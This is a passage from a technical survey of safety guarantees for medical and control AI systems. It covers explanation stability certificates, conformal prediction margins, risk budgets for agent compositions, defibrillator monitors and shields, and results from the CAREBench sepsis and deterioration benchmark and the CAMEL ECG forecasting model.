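A high average does not rule out a rare bad case, as the X-ray example shows. Suppose 147 of 196 patches are hidden, and revealing one of them always changes the diagnosis. Almost all random selections of up to four patches contain exactly four, so about 4 in 147 include the harmful one. The stability rate is then about 97 percent, although the hard radius is zero. At a radius of one, 150 random draws would miss the harmful patch about 36 percent of the time, while revealing the 147 patches one by one would always find it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that statistical certificates may not be enough where the stakes are high. Their results also depend on how the software hides features and how many it marks.

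The paper also finds that milder smoothing, with λ of 0.5 or more, often raised the stability rate while reducing accuracy only modestly. Many sudden changes of prediction depend on several patches appearing together. If an effect needs three particular patches, it survives only in copies that keep all three, which at λ = 0.8 is about half of them. Jin and colleagues prove a related bound. If their analysis guarantees a stability rate of at least 80 percent, smoothing with λ = 0.75 raises the guaranteed rate to 85 percent, provided the prediction's winning margin stays the same.

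### Stable but wrong

All of these definitions compare predictions with each other, not with the patient's actual condition, so a classifier that gives every X-ray the same answer satisfies them perfectly, as it does local robustness. Heavy smoothing pushes a classifier toward giving constant answers. At λ = 0 it receives only blank images, so its answer never changes.

A network can also make a correct prediction for a bad reason. Suppose one hospital treats most of the pneumonia cases and prints a letter in the corner of its X-rays, and the network has learned to look for the letter. An explanation that marks the corner may be very stable. It is useless for treating the patient, but it would show an engineer a fault in the network that can't be found by measuring accuracy on X-rays from the same hospital.

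A valid stability certificate can still mislead a doctor. It shows that the marked patches are enough for the prediction, but other patches might have been enough too. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, patches from either lung alone may be enough to predict it. An explanation that marks only the left lung would then be stable, but a doctor might wrongly conclude that the right lung is clear.

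Instability may also sometimes be correct, because new evidence can rightly weaken a diagnosis. DebugML argues for stability on the grounds that revealing more of an image should strengthen the evidence for the prediction. But a pale area may look like pneumonia until the next patch shows that it is the edge of the heart, and a radiologist would change their mind too. To be stable, an explanation would have to mark enough of the surroundings to rule out such surprises. That seems reasonable, but it makes the explanation larger and so less specific.

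Finally, the tests use images that hospitals don't produce, such as an X-ray with three quarters of its area blank. This is a severe distribution shift, so a network's response to it may reveal little about how the network handles a complete X-ray. Xue and colleagues reply that Vision Transformers stay accurate with much of an image missing, but this is less reassuring for the X-ray example, which used a network with a different design.

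### Features a surgeon would recognise

Even an accurate explanation may be hard to use if it consists of square patches. Surgeons removing a gallbladder think in terms of organs, and before cutting they look for a particular view that shows where it is safe to operate. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) measures how well software can group pixels into units that experts use. Two of its six datasets are medical. One has 1,015 images from gallbladder operations, on which surgeons outlined structures such as the liver and the gallbladder. The other has 28,868 chest X-rays, on which a pre-trained network, rather than radiologists, outlined 14 anatomical structures.

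The score for a group of pixels is its overlap with the best-matching structure, divided by the total area the two cover. If a group has 60 pixels, the liver has 80 and they share 40, the score is 40 / (60 + 80 − 40) = 0.4. Each pixel then receives the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if none does, and the image's score is the average over all pixels. Jin and colleagues report these results, among others:

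| How the software groups pixels | Surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Quickshift, which joins similar neighbouring pixels | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random groups | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| A grid of equal squares | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| The whole image as one group | 0.46 | 0.22 |

A perfect score is 1, so Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods match expert knowledge poorly. On the surgical images, random groups did better than the grid of squares, the kind of unit that the stability certificates for images use.

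The last row of the table also points to a flaw in the score. Treating the whole image as one group beat every method on surgery, although it gives a surgeon no useful information. Its score is the share of the image that the largest outlined structure fills, which averages 46 percent. Marking everything also trivially makes an explanation stable, so neither the score nor stability is much use unless something else keeps the marked regions small.

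A good score would still not show that the classifier relied on the organs, because the benchmark rates the groups of pixels, not the reasons for a prediction. *T-FIX* (2025) extends expert alignment to written explanations, such as NEURON's narratives. None of the experiments on stability or expert features measured whether the explanations help doctors make better decisions.

The two lines of work could be combined, because the proof behind multiplicative smoothing applies to any grouping of pixels. Larger groups might make smoothing unnecessary. If software divided a chest X-ray into 14 anatomical regions, there would be only 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, ways to hide or reveal them. At a thousand images a second, a computer could run the original classifier on all of them in about 16 seconds and determine exactly whether an explanation is fully stable. The explanation would be in terms radiologists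 use, but a region as large as a lung would not show where in the lung to look.

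## Probabilistic guarantees and runtime monitors

The stability rate replaces a worst-case guarantee about an explanation with a probabilistic one. *Conformal prediction* gives a probabilistic guarantee about the prediction itself. It adds a margin of error that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, and it works with any trained model, however large.

### The 900th smallest error

Suppose a network forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, and a hospital wants a margin that is wide enough 90 percent of the time. The hospital takes 999 patients excluded from training, picks one forecast for each, and records its absolute error, called a *calibration score*. The margin is the 900th smallest score. If that is 18 mg/dL, a forecast of 110 for the next patient becomes an interval from 92 to 128.

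The new patient's error, still unknown, would be the thousandth score. If this patient comes from the same population as the other 999, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is no larger than the margin at 900 of those ranks, so the interval contains the true value with probability 90%.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. With K scores and an error rate of δ, the margin is the score in position

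⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With only eight patients and a 10 percent error rate, the rule asks for the ninth of eight scores, so no finite margin carries the guarantee. Nine patients are just enough, and the margin is then the largest of their errors.

The argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, though a less accurate network gets a wider margin. The argument does require *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the patients, including the new one, would not change any probabilities. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but 999 readings from one patient followed by a reading from another do not.

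Classifiers need a different score, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The output is a *prediction set*, which contains every label whose score is within the margin. The set might contain only pneumonia for a clear X-ray, but both pneumonia and heart failure for an ambiguous one.

### An average over patients

The 90 percent guarantee is an average over all patients, so the interval can be much less reliable for some of them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have failing kidneys. If the interval is right for 18 percent of these patients and 98 percent of the others, it is right for 18 + 882 = 900 patients in 1,000, as guaranteed. A hospital can calibrate separately for a group it knows about, if it has enough patients in that group. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* that a guarantee for every possible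 input is much stronger and hard to achieve in practice.

The 90 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky choice of 999 patients can give a margin that covers only 88 percent of future patients. Park and colleagues, who include Osbert Bastani, therefore use a PAC guarantee, which has a separate confidence level for the calibration data. To be 95 percent sure that at most 10 percent of future intervals miss, the hospital can allow only about 84 misses, instead of 99, among its 999 patients. The margin is then roughly the 915th score.

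Neither version survives distribution shift. Park and colleagues tested this with images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. They calibrated on all the styles together, aiming for at most 10 percent misses, and then used the prediction sets on one style at a time:

| Images in use | Standard sets: misses | Labels per set | Corrected sets: misses | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six styles | 9.4% | 10.5 | 7.0% | 17.0 |
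| Sketches | 14.2% | 13.1 | 7.8% | 40.3 |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 36.4 | 7.8% | 216.4 |

The correction makes the calibration data resemble the new data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 calibration patients are over 65, but at a new hospital 60 percent are. Older patients are three times as common there as in the calibration data, and younger ones half as common. Keeping all the older patients and a random sixth of the younger ones leaves 200 + 133 = 333 patients with the right mix, but discards two thirds of the data. In practice these ratios are estimates, so the method uses the least favourable values within a confidence interval, which makes the prediction sets larger still.

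For infographics, the corrected sets keep their guarantee by listing 216 of the 345 possible labels. The classifier gets 71 percent of infographics wrong, and no calibration method can make up for that. Sets this large give a user very little information about the correct label, but they do show that the model handles these images poorly.

The correction needs unlabelled data from the new hospital and an assumption about how smoothly the two populations vary. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that PAC prediction sets are uninformative if the shift is completely unknown. The correction also assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels hasn't changed, which would be false if a new virus caused a different illness with the same blood results. Bastani and colleagues have also worked on *label shift*, in which the mix of diseases changes but each disease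 looks the same. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites that work.

### Margins for a whole run

Lindemann and colleagues use conformal prediction to verify complete systems before and during use. The method depends on choosing a score that measures how close a run comes to violating the specification.

For example, an engineer could check an insulin controller before use by simulating one night for each of 999 virtual patients and scoring each night as 70 minus the lowest glucose level. For a 1 percent error rate, the rule selects the 990th smallest score. If that is −4, the next virtual patient's glucose stays at or above 74 with probability at least 99 percent. The engineer never computes a reachable set, so the size of the network doesn't matter. But the guarantee covers only patients like those the simulator generates, and it sets no limit on how low glucose falls in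 the remaining 1 percent.

During use, a monitor can subtract the margin from each forecast to estimate how low glucose might go. With a margin of 18, a forecast of 95 means that glucose will probably be at least 77 in half an hour. With a forecast of 80, it could be as low as 62, so the monitor raises an alarm. The margin may no longer hold if the alarm leads someone to reduce the insulin, because the calibration patients received no such help and the new patient is no longer exchangeable with them. Recalibrating with the monitor in place changes the margin, which changes when the alarm sounds.

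If each of ten margins, one per time point, holds with 90 percent probability, the probability that all ten hold can be lower than 90 percent. The *union bound* limits the probability of at least one failure to the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Ten margins that each fail in 10 percent of runs could produce at least one failure in every run. To guarantee 90 percent overall with this bound, each margin must hold with 99 percent probability.

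The same bound applies to neurosymbolic programs, even when the network's errors are related. The network can output a prediction set for each CURB-65 finding, and the program can compute the score for every combination of values in those sets and output the range. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) cites a conformal method that Ramalingam, Park and Bastani developed for such programs.

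### Dividing a risk budget

Giving every component the same share of the permitted risk is wasteful when some are riskier than others. In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) divide the risk more efficiently and also choose which components to use. They call each component an *agent*, which can be a drone's policy for crossing one room or a language model that looks up documents. An *agent graph* has an arrow for each agent, and every path from start to finish is a sequence of agents that can do the whole job.

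Each agent's behaviour gets a numerical *loss*. In one example, a drone can fly to its destination through either of two rooms, and the loss is larger the closer the drone comes to an obstacle. The loss of a whole path is the largest loss along it, because staying far from obstacles in one room doesn't make up for a crash in the next.

Shabadi and Alur compare paths by their *value-at-risk*. For a risk budget of 10 percent, this is the loss that the path stays within on 90 percent of runs. Here is an invented path with two legs, showing the clearance that each leg maintains on all but a given share of flights:

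| Share of flights excluded | Clearance on first leg | Clearance on second leg |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| 5% | 0.4 m | 0.7 m |
| 8% | 0.6 m | 0.8 m |

Splitting the 10 percent failure budget equally between the two legs guarantees a clearance of only 0.4 metres, the smaller of the two legs' clearances at 5 percent. Allocating 8 percent to the first leg and 2 percent to the second guarantees 0.6 metres. By the union bound, the drone keeps at least that clearance over both legs on at least 90 percent of flights.

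The algorithm, BucketedVaR, divides the budget into equal portions and works through the graph from the start. For each room and each amount of budget spent so far, it stores the best route found. To extend a route, it tries every way of dividing the budget between the route and the new leg. It therefore doesn't list all the paths, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the graph.

In tests on simulated control tasks, including DiRL's 16-room building and robot arm, BucketedVaR found the same best path as a search through every path. Its bounds were within a couple of percentage points of the intended probability. In the 16-room task, it divided a total risk of 10 percent among the eight agents on the chosen path, giving each between 0 and 2.3 percent. The bounds stayed tight when Shabadi and Alur lengthened the path to 40 agents.

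The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. It subtracts an allowance for sampling error:

γ = |V| · √( ln(2(d + 1)²|V|² / δ) / 2n ),

where |V| is the number of points in the graph, d the number of portions, n the number of samples and 1 − δ the confidence. For the four-room drone example with 100 portions, 10,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, γ is about 0.11. A bound intended to hold on 90 percent of runs is then proven to hold on only 79 percent. Reducing the allowance to one percentage point would take about 1.3 million samples.

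Value-at-risk also does not measure how bad the excluded runs are. Two paths can both keep 0.6 metres of clearance on 90 percent of flights, even if one falls slightly short of that distance on the rest and the other crashes. To capture this difference, BucketedVaR can estimate the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss over the worst 10 percent of runs, by averaging results it has already computed.

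When the agents' losses are independent, the union bound is only slightly too cautious. For a 10 percent budget and unlimited samples, the path found is at most half a percentage point from the best. In an artificial test, the estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5, but not when losses were perfectly correlated. High correlation is plausible in a hospital, where one very sick patient can raise every component's loss at once. The bound would still be safe, but it could be too cautious to identify the best path. Some losses are also hard to measure. A computer can measure a drone's clearance exactly, but scoring how much a language model has made up may require another language model, and Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that its scores can be noisy.

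### A defibrillator's rules as queries

All these guarantees still allow some runs to fail, so a deployed system also needs a monitor that watches each run. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart this way. If the ventricles start to beat dangerously fast, it can deliver a shock of around 700 volts. A fast rhythm that begins in the atria can produce the same heart rate but usually needs no shock. The device has to tell the two apart on a battery that must last for years, because replacing it requires surgery.

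Such a monitor receives an endless stream of readings and can't store them all. *Quantitative regular expressions* (QREs) are a language for writing such programs. An ordinary regular expression describes a pattern in a sequence. If 1 marks a ventricular beat and 0 its absence, the pattern 0\*1 matches any number of zeros followed by a one, so it describes the wait for the next beat. A QRE attaches a calculation to the pattern, such as counting the zeros. Engineers can repeat QREs, run them in parallel or in sequence, and feed the results of one into another.

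Quantitative regular expressions (QREs) suit rules that are awkward to write in temporal logic. One test for a dangerous heart rhythm checks whether the heart rate rises by at least 20 percent from one group of four beats to the next. Abbas, Rodionova and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative Regular Expressions for Arrhythmia Detection Algorithms*, show that a temporal logic formula for this test must include the times of nine beats, each nested inside the one before. A QRE matches four beats, then four more, and compares the averages.

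In *Real-Time Decision Policies With Predictable Performance*, Abbas, Alur and colleagues (2018) wrote the full detection algorithm of a Boston Scientific defibrillator as a chain of four queries. The first measures the intervals between beats, and the second keeps totals for the last ten. The third starts a five-second observation period if three intervals in a row are short and so are eight of the last ten. The fourth decides whether to treat. If the ventricles beat more than 10 times a minute faster than the atria, the problem almost certainly started in the ventricles. If the rhythm slows during the observation period, the device gives no shock.

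The compiler guarantees that the time and memory needed for each reading don't grow with the length of the stream. To make this possible, the language accepts only patterns that can match a stream in only one way. It rejects "anything, then a beat, then anything", because in a stream with two beats, either could be the beat in the pattern, and the program would have to track both possibilities. The fixed amount of memory can still be substantial, since watching five seconds of a stream at 256 readings a second requires storing 1,280 readings.

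The compiler can also add up the energy used by the basic operations to get an upper bound on each query's energy use. On more than 2,000 randomly generated queries, ranking by this bound had a correlation of 0.959 with ranking by measured energy use. The figures for the basic operations were averages measured on Intel processors, so they can help an engineer choose between two designs but can't be used to prove how long an implant's battery will last.

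Abbas and colleagues tested three versions of the algorithm on 960 simulated episodes, half of them dangerous. All three detected every dangerous episode. Shortening the monitoring period to one second saved energy but caused more unnecessary shocks, because fewer rhythms had time to settle by themselves.

### Scoring what a network thinks it sees

The defibrillator's queries treat each beat as certain, but a neural network that processes video or speech outputs only scores, such as 0.9 for "car". *LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Alur's group and Toyota, combines such scores over time into a single score for a temporal logic formula.

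Their example is "a car is present until a pedestrian appears", over four frames of video. LogSTOP starts at the last frame and works backwards. If p and c are the scores for the pedestrian and the car in a frame, and s is the formula's score from the next frame on, the new score is

p + c·s − p·c·s.

This is the probability that there is a pedestrian now, or that there is a car now and the formula holds from the next frame, calculated as if these events were independent.

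| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Formula, from this frame on | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The detector probably missed the car in the second frame, perhaps because something passed in front of it. So LogSTOP first averages each score with its neighbours. The car's score in that frame rises to 0.63, and the formula's overall score rises from 0.21 to 0.29.

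Whether 0.29 counts as a match depends on the threshold. A fixed threshold of 0.5 works poorly because the products shrink with length. A car that scores 0.95 in each of 50 frames gets 0.08 for "always a car". Khare and colleagues instead set the threshold to the score of an imaginary video in which every detection is borderline, meaning that the object is present about half the time at that score. For this detector, the borderline score is 0.5 for a car and 0.15 for a pedestrian. The borderline video then scores 0.25, so the example matches with averaging but not without it.

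On 7,468 video clips, LogSTOP reached a balanced accuracy of 80 percent, where guessing gives 50. LongVA, a video-language model that answered the questions directly, reached 63 percent. On questions about the speaker's emotions in speech, LogSTOP reached 84 percent and the better of two audio-language models reached 68. The language models were small, with about seven billion parameters in the video model, so the results don't show how the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

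Comparing LogSTOP with an older scoring method, which takes the minimum score for "and" and the maximum for "or", is a fairer test of LogSTOP's formula. With the same detector and preparation, the older method reached 77 percent, so most of LogSTOP's advantage over the language models comes from using explicit logic. The formula made a clearer difference in searches for relevant videos, where, with one detector, LogSTOP's top result was relevant for 81 percent of queries, compared with 69 percent for the older method. The adaptive threshold mattered most for matching, while averaging the frames improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

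LogSTOP's score is not a guaranteed probability, because neighbouring frames are far from independent. Khare and colleagues describe the method as a practical substitute for an exact calculation, which would take much longer. LogSTOP's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the video and of the formula.

### Replacing an action in time

A monitor that only raises an alarm may do so too late to prevent a violation. A *shield* checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any action that could make a violation unavoidable.

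Imagine a cart that rolls towards a wall. At each step its controller can raise or lower the speed by 1 metre per step or leave it alone, and the cart then moves at the new speed. The cart is now moving at speed 3, with 8 metres to go, and the learned policy chooses to accelerate to 4. That wouldn't cause an immediate collision, because 4 metres would remain. But braking from speed 4 takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres, so a crash would then be certain. The shield allows speed v only if the distance left after the move is at least

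v(v − 1) / 2,

the distance needed to stop. Speed 3 leaves 5 metres and needs only 3, so the shield substitutes that. If the cart starts in a safe state, braking is always allowed, and the shield never runs out of options.

The policy can be a network of any size, because the proof concerns only the shield. But the designer has to know the specification, what every action can lead to, and from which states the system can still avoid a violation. For the cart, a formula identifies those states. In general, software has to work backwards from the violations, and the number of states can explode, as it does in model checking. The model of what each action does also has to be right. If the floor is wet and the cart needs two steps to lose each unit of speed, it will crash at the speed of 3 that the shield selects.

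Simplex designs switch to a backup controller instead of replacing single actions as a shield does. In the insulin controller, for example, the backup turns off the pump. Zheng and colleagues put a switch or shield in the bottom layer of their proposed design for systems that use large AI models, so that safety doesn't depend on verifying the models. Both methods need a safe action to fall back on. A cart can stop, but a patient in septic shock may be harmed by either giving or withholding a drug, so there may be no safe default.

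### When the truth is unknown

The shield also needs an accurate measurement of the cart's position. If the sensor reports 8 metres when the true distance is 5, speed 3 leaves only 2 metres, and the cart hits the wall even though the shield followed its rule. Adding a conformal margin to the sensor's reading helps, but if the margin covers the error with 90 percent probability at each step, the probability that it covers every error over the whole journey can be lower.

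The defibrillator test had the same gap. The heart model supplied the exact time of each beat, but a real device has to find beats in a noisy electrical signal. According to the 2016 paper by Abbas and colleagues, missed and false beats can account for as much as 10 percent of a defibrillator's wrong decisions. The perfect detection rate in the simulations therefore measures how well the rules work when they are given the exact beat times.

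Averaging corrects some errors of this kind but can also erase real events. When LogSTOP raised the car's score in the second frame, it could not check whether the car was hidden or had gone. In a heart monitor, the same step could remove a real pause. Khare and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the amount of averaging, so it is right more often than wrong on those examples, but true labels are unavailable when the system is running.

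Zheng and colleagues argue that better perception alone can't remove this uncertainty. They want components to report "unknown" when readings are missing or too uncertain, instead of presenting a guess as fact. The rest of the system can then slow down or call a person. But a sensor that has drifted can produce steady, plausible readings that don't trigger an "unknown" report.

Conformal prediction has the same problem because its calibration scores compare predictions with recorded answers. If the glucose sensor reads 15 mg/dL too high for everyone, the interval can cover the next sensor reading and still miss the patient's actual blood glucose. A blood test can reveal that error within minutes, but for a condition that doctors diagnose by judgment, the recorded answer may arrive days later, and two doctors may record different answers.

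## Predicting sepsis, deterioration and cardiac events

Doctors diagnose sepsis by judgment. Alur leads a project at Penn that aims to predict sepsis and other emergencies. *AI Meets Medicine* (Scheffler, 2024) reports that the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, awarded the project $7 million over four years. Its announced goal is to help clinicians predict how patients with breast cancer, heart attacks and sepsis will respond to treatment.

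The text of the award, copied by the contracts database HigherGov, gives the sum as $6,850,181 and the end date as August 2028. The research aims include building medical knowledge into learned models, explaining the models' recommendations to clinicians, and establishing worst-case safety guarantees. The medical aims are to prevent cardiac arrest in hospital, to start palliative care early alongside cancer treatment, and to diagnose and treat sepsis in time. Cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping, is different from a heart attack, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. The project's published heart research is about abnormal rhythms, some of which cause cardiac arrest.

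The US register of clinical trials also lists the project, and WhichTrial's *Safe and Explainable AI* reproduces the entry. The study started in November 2025 and should finish in November 2028. Its eligibility criteria cover adults treated at Penn's hospitals as far back as 2017, so much of the data comes from past patients.

By late 2026, the award had funded work including a benchmark called CAREBench and a heart-rhythm model called CAMEL. Both papers measure predictions on recorded patient data, but neither proves a worst-case guarantee.

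### Six predictions from hospital records

Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, introduced CAREBench to test how accurate a patient's risk score is and how steady it stays as new measurements arrive. Alur, Naik and Wong are among the co-authors. The benchmark has six tasks from three public datasets:

| Event to predict | Dataset | Cases | Share with the event | Time window | Best AUC |
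|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerously high potassium | EHRShot | 5,900 | 4.0% | 1 hour | 0.81 |
| Dangerously low glucose | EHRShot | 5,900 | 5.9% | 1 hour | 0.79 |
| Deterioration | MC-MED | 68,000 | 13.2% | 1.5 hours | 0.70 |
| Sepsis | MC-MED | 11,000 | 3.6% | 1.5 hours | 0.69 |
| Transfer to intensive care | MIMIC-IV | 60,000 | 9.0% | 6 hours | 0.89 |
| Death in hospital | MIMIC-IV | 30,000 | 12.5% | 12 hours | 0.86 |

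Deterioration means that a patient who arrived with normal vital signs develops a fast heart rate, low blood pressure or low oxygen. MC-MED covers emergency department visits and includes continuous heart traces as well as ordinary records.

To measure accuracy, the researchers used one prediction per case, made at a single time. They matched the time since admission between patients who had the event and those who did not. Otherwise, a model could have scored well just by learning that patients who have been in hospital longer tend to be healthier, or sicker.

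The researchers compared six models. XGBoost and random forest each combine many decision trees, and used summary statistics of 30 common measurements. Mamba and GPT-2 are small neural networks that process the record as a sequence, and the researchers trained them on each dataset. A variant of GPT-2 first predicts the patient's next measurements and then derives a risk from them. The sixth model was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. The researchers tested it *zero-shot*, meaning without training it on any of the tasks. They gave it instructions and the record as text, and it wrote a risk between 0 and 1.

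GPT-2 had the highest AUC on three tasks, random forest on sepsis, and Qwen3-32B on deaths in hospital. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 against 0.81 for XGBoost, which is impressive for a model with no training on the task. But it had an advantage over the tree models, which used no text, because its prompt included the latest radiology report where there was one.

### What the sepsis scores mean at the bedside

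Labeling records by computer requires a written definition of sepsis. Keoliya and colleagues required a blood culture, about three days of antibiotics, and a sign of organ failure such as high lactate. The first two conditions depend on what doctors did, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed could be labeled as not having it, and a model that correctly predicted it would be marked wrong.

The researchers also left out patients whose sepsis began within 90 minutes of arrival, because there was no time to forecast it. This is reasonable, but most sepsis cases in the data met the definition within two hours of admission, so the test excludes many of the sepsis patients an emergency department sees.

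The best AUC on sepsis was 0.69. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but because sepsis is rare even in this group, *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, is a better measure of how reliable the alerts would be. The best average precision across all alert thresholds was about 0.09, roughly two and a half times the 0.036 expected from random guessing, which equals the share of patients who develop sepsis. At that precision, about ten of every eleven alerts would be false.

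The F1 score combines precision with *recall*, the share of true cases that a model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

XGBoost scored 0.12 on sepsis. A model that catches half the cases with a precision of 7 percent would get the same score. Out of 1,000 visits, 36 lead to sepsis, so such a model would find 18 of them and raise about 240 false alerts. Everyone in the group already had an abnormal temperature and at least one other warning sign, so a doctor would probably be watching them anyway.

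False alerts could be more frequent in continuous use, because a monitor that recalculates the risk every few minutes has many chances to raise one for the same patient.

The alert threshold also matters. When predicting deaths in hospital, random forest ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.81. But its F1 score was zero, because with alerts set at a risk of 0.5 it didn't correctly flag any patient who died.

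Newer models have much higher reported figures. *Clinically Interpretable Sepsis Early Warning via LLM-Guided Simulation of Temporal Physiological Dynamics* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.861 for predictions made 24 hours before sepsis begins and 0.903 at four hours. The comparison with CAREBench is loose because the tasks differ. Counting back from onset also requires knowing that sepsis occurred. Even an AUC of 0.90 allows many false alerts. A model with that AUC might detect 82 percent of cases and wrongly flag 18 percent of the other patients. If 3.6 percent of patients develop sepsis, about 15 percent of its alerts would be correct.

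### Measuring how much a risk score jumps

Two models with the same AUC can behave very differently from minute to minute. If a patient's risk is 0.2 at noon, 0.8 at ten past and 0.3 at twenty past, with nothing new in the record except a routine pulse reading, a nurse will soon stop looking at it. Keoliya and colleagues therefore added a stability score. They froze each trained model, added or removed the latest measurements, and recorded how the risk changed. The score is the average of

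|f(t) − f(t′)| / |t − t′|

over all pairs of times t and t′ up to ten minutes apart, where f(t) is the risk at time t. Lower is better. They chose ten minutes after consulting clinicians, as a period over which abrupt swings would be implausible.

Suppose the risk rises from 0.30 to 0.70 in ten minutes, a sixth of an hour. This pair contributes 0.40 / (1/6) = 2.4 per hour. If the risk then falls to 0.65 over the next ten minutes, the second pair contributes 0.3 per hour, and the patient's score is the average, 1.35.

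A second measure, the *flip count*, is the number of times the risk crosses the alert threshold of 0.5. In the example, the flip count is one.

Qwen3-32B was the least stable model on every task. The paper's main results give it stability scores of 10.7 on the potassium task and 11.7 on the glucose task, where higher means less stable, while every other model scored below 0.03. The appendix instead gives 0.28 and 0.25. The two versions differ by a factor of 38 for potassium and 47 for glucose, so a change of units can't explain the discrepancy. Keoliya and colleagues describe the gap between Qwen3-32B and the other models as an order of magnitude, which fits the appendix. With the larger figures, its score would be more than 400 times that of the next least stable model. Qwen3-32B comes last in both versions, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

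The flip counts don't have this problem. Qwen3-32B's alert changed state 2.8 times per patient on the two blood-test tasks, compared with 1.7 for GPT-2 and 0.3 for the variant that predicts measurements first. On deterioration, Qwen3-32B's alert changed five times per patient. One possible cause is that language models tend to turn a graded risk into an overconfident yes or no, so a changed estimate can jump from 0.1 to 0.9. *TRIAGE* describes this tendency and presents a method for training models to give better-graded risks.

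Qwen3-32B dates from April 2025, and much stronger models now exist. The researchers also didn't fine-tune it or take the obvious step of averaging several of its answers to make them more consistent. So these results are weak evidence about what a language model could do in 2026.

Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their stability score penalises real changes in the patient. If someone starts bleeding internally, the predicted risk should jump. The score also depends on how often the hospital takes measurements, and tends to be worse on densely sampled data such as MC-MED.

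The score is also a problem as a safety property because it is an average, which can be low even when the risk jumps sharply. The researchers call it a modified local Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant bounds the largest change. If the predicted risk stays flat over 99 pairs of readings and jumps from 0.30 to 0.70 over one, the score is 2.4 / 100 = 0.024, about the same as GPT-2's on the potassium task.

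The score also excludes changes between readings more than ten minutes apart. On sepsis, the GPT-2 variant had a nearly perfect stability score of 0.0001, but its alert still changed state 1.15 times per patient. Either its predicted risks were almost exactly at the threshold, or they changed between readings more than ten minutes apart.

### A language model for heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through several *leads*, each of which gives a different view of the same beats. Existing language models for ECGs generally describe ten-second recordings. *CAMEL* (Velingker, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that takes longer recordings and predicts what comes next.

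The main change is in how the signal enters the language model. CAMEL cuts each lead into one-second pieces of 256 readings. A small network compresses each piece into 64 numbers, and a linear layer converts these into the same form as a word, so that MedGemma, the underlying medical language model, can process ECG signals and text together. A standard ten-second, 12-lead ECG takes up 120 of these "words", and ten minutes of a single lead takes up 600, plus a few markers. Language models normally process each word using only the words before it. CAMEL lets pieces from the same second inform each other in both directions, because all leads show the same heart at the same moment.

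Velingker and colleagues trained it in five stages:

1. The small network learned to compress and rebuild over a billion one-second pieces of ECG.
2. The whole model answered 20 million short questions, mostly about diagnoses.
3. It answered questions about measurements, such as the length of a particular beat.
4. It learned from about 420,000 conversations about ECGs, written by Google's Gemini.
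5. It learned to forecast, from examples with explanations that Gemini wrote using criteria checked by cardiologists.

The forecasting benchmark, ECGForecastBench, uses single-lead recordings that Canadian patients wore for one to two weeks. The model receives a stretch of normal rhythm and predicts whether the heart will be in normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter between one and ten minutes later. In both abnormal rhythms, the upper chambers beat much too fast. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for predictions one minute ahead:

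| Length of recording | CAMEL | XGBoost | Convolutional network | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 63 | 60 | 47 | 43 |
| 1 minute | 69 | 57 | 54 | 48 |
| 10 minutes | 73 | 55 | 53 | 51 |

CAMEL's lead over XGBoost grows from 4 points to 18 as the recording gets longer, which supports the case for long inputs. Overall, Velingker and colleagues report a gain of 12.4 points over models trained for the task and 21.1 over other language models. They call CAMEL's results zero-shot, but its fifth training stage used forecasting examples from different records in the same collection. GPT-5.2 was not trained on such examples, so XGBoost and the convolutional network are the fairer comparison.

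CAMEL's results on more familiar tasks were mixed. It gained seven points on average on ECGBench, an existing benchmark, and was the best model on seven of 17 diagnostic tasks. Like other language models, it did badly when there were many possible diagnoses.

CAMEL also explains its forecasts by citing measurements, such as the variation between beats, that a doctor can check against the trace. But Gemini wrote the training explanations to fit known outcomes, so CAMEL learned to produce text that resembles a good explanation, and there is no evidence that its forecasts depend on the reasons it gives. The proofs about the stability of explanations don't cover this kind of text.

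Sometimes a simple rule would improve CAMEL's output. In one published example, CAMEL correctly calculates a heart rate of 73 beats per minute from a gap of 819 milliseconds between beats. It then reports, without comment, that the signal took 227 milliseconds to get from the upper to the lower chambers. Cardiologists usually treat anything over 200 milliseconds as prolonged, and one line of code could have flagged the value. The human report for the same trace calls the interval "at the upper limit", so CAMEL either measured it wrongly or left out a finding.

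### From atrial fibrillation to cardiac arrest

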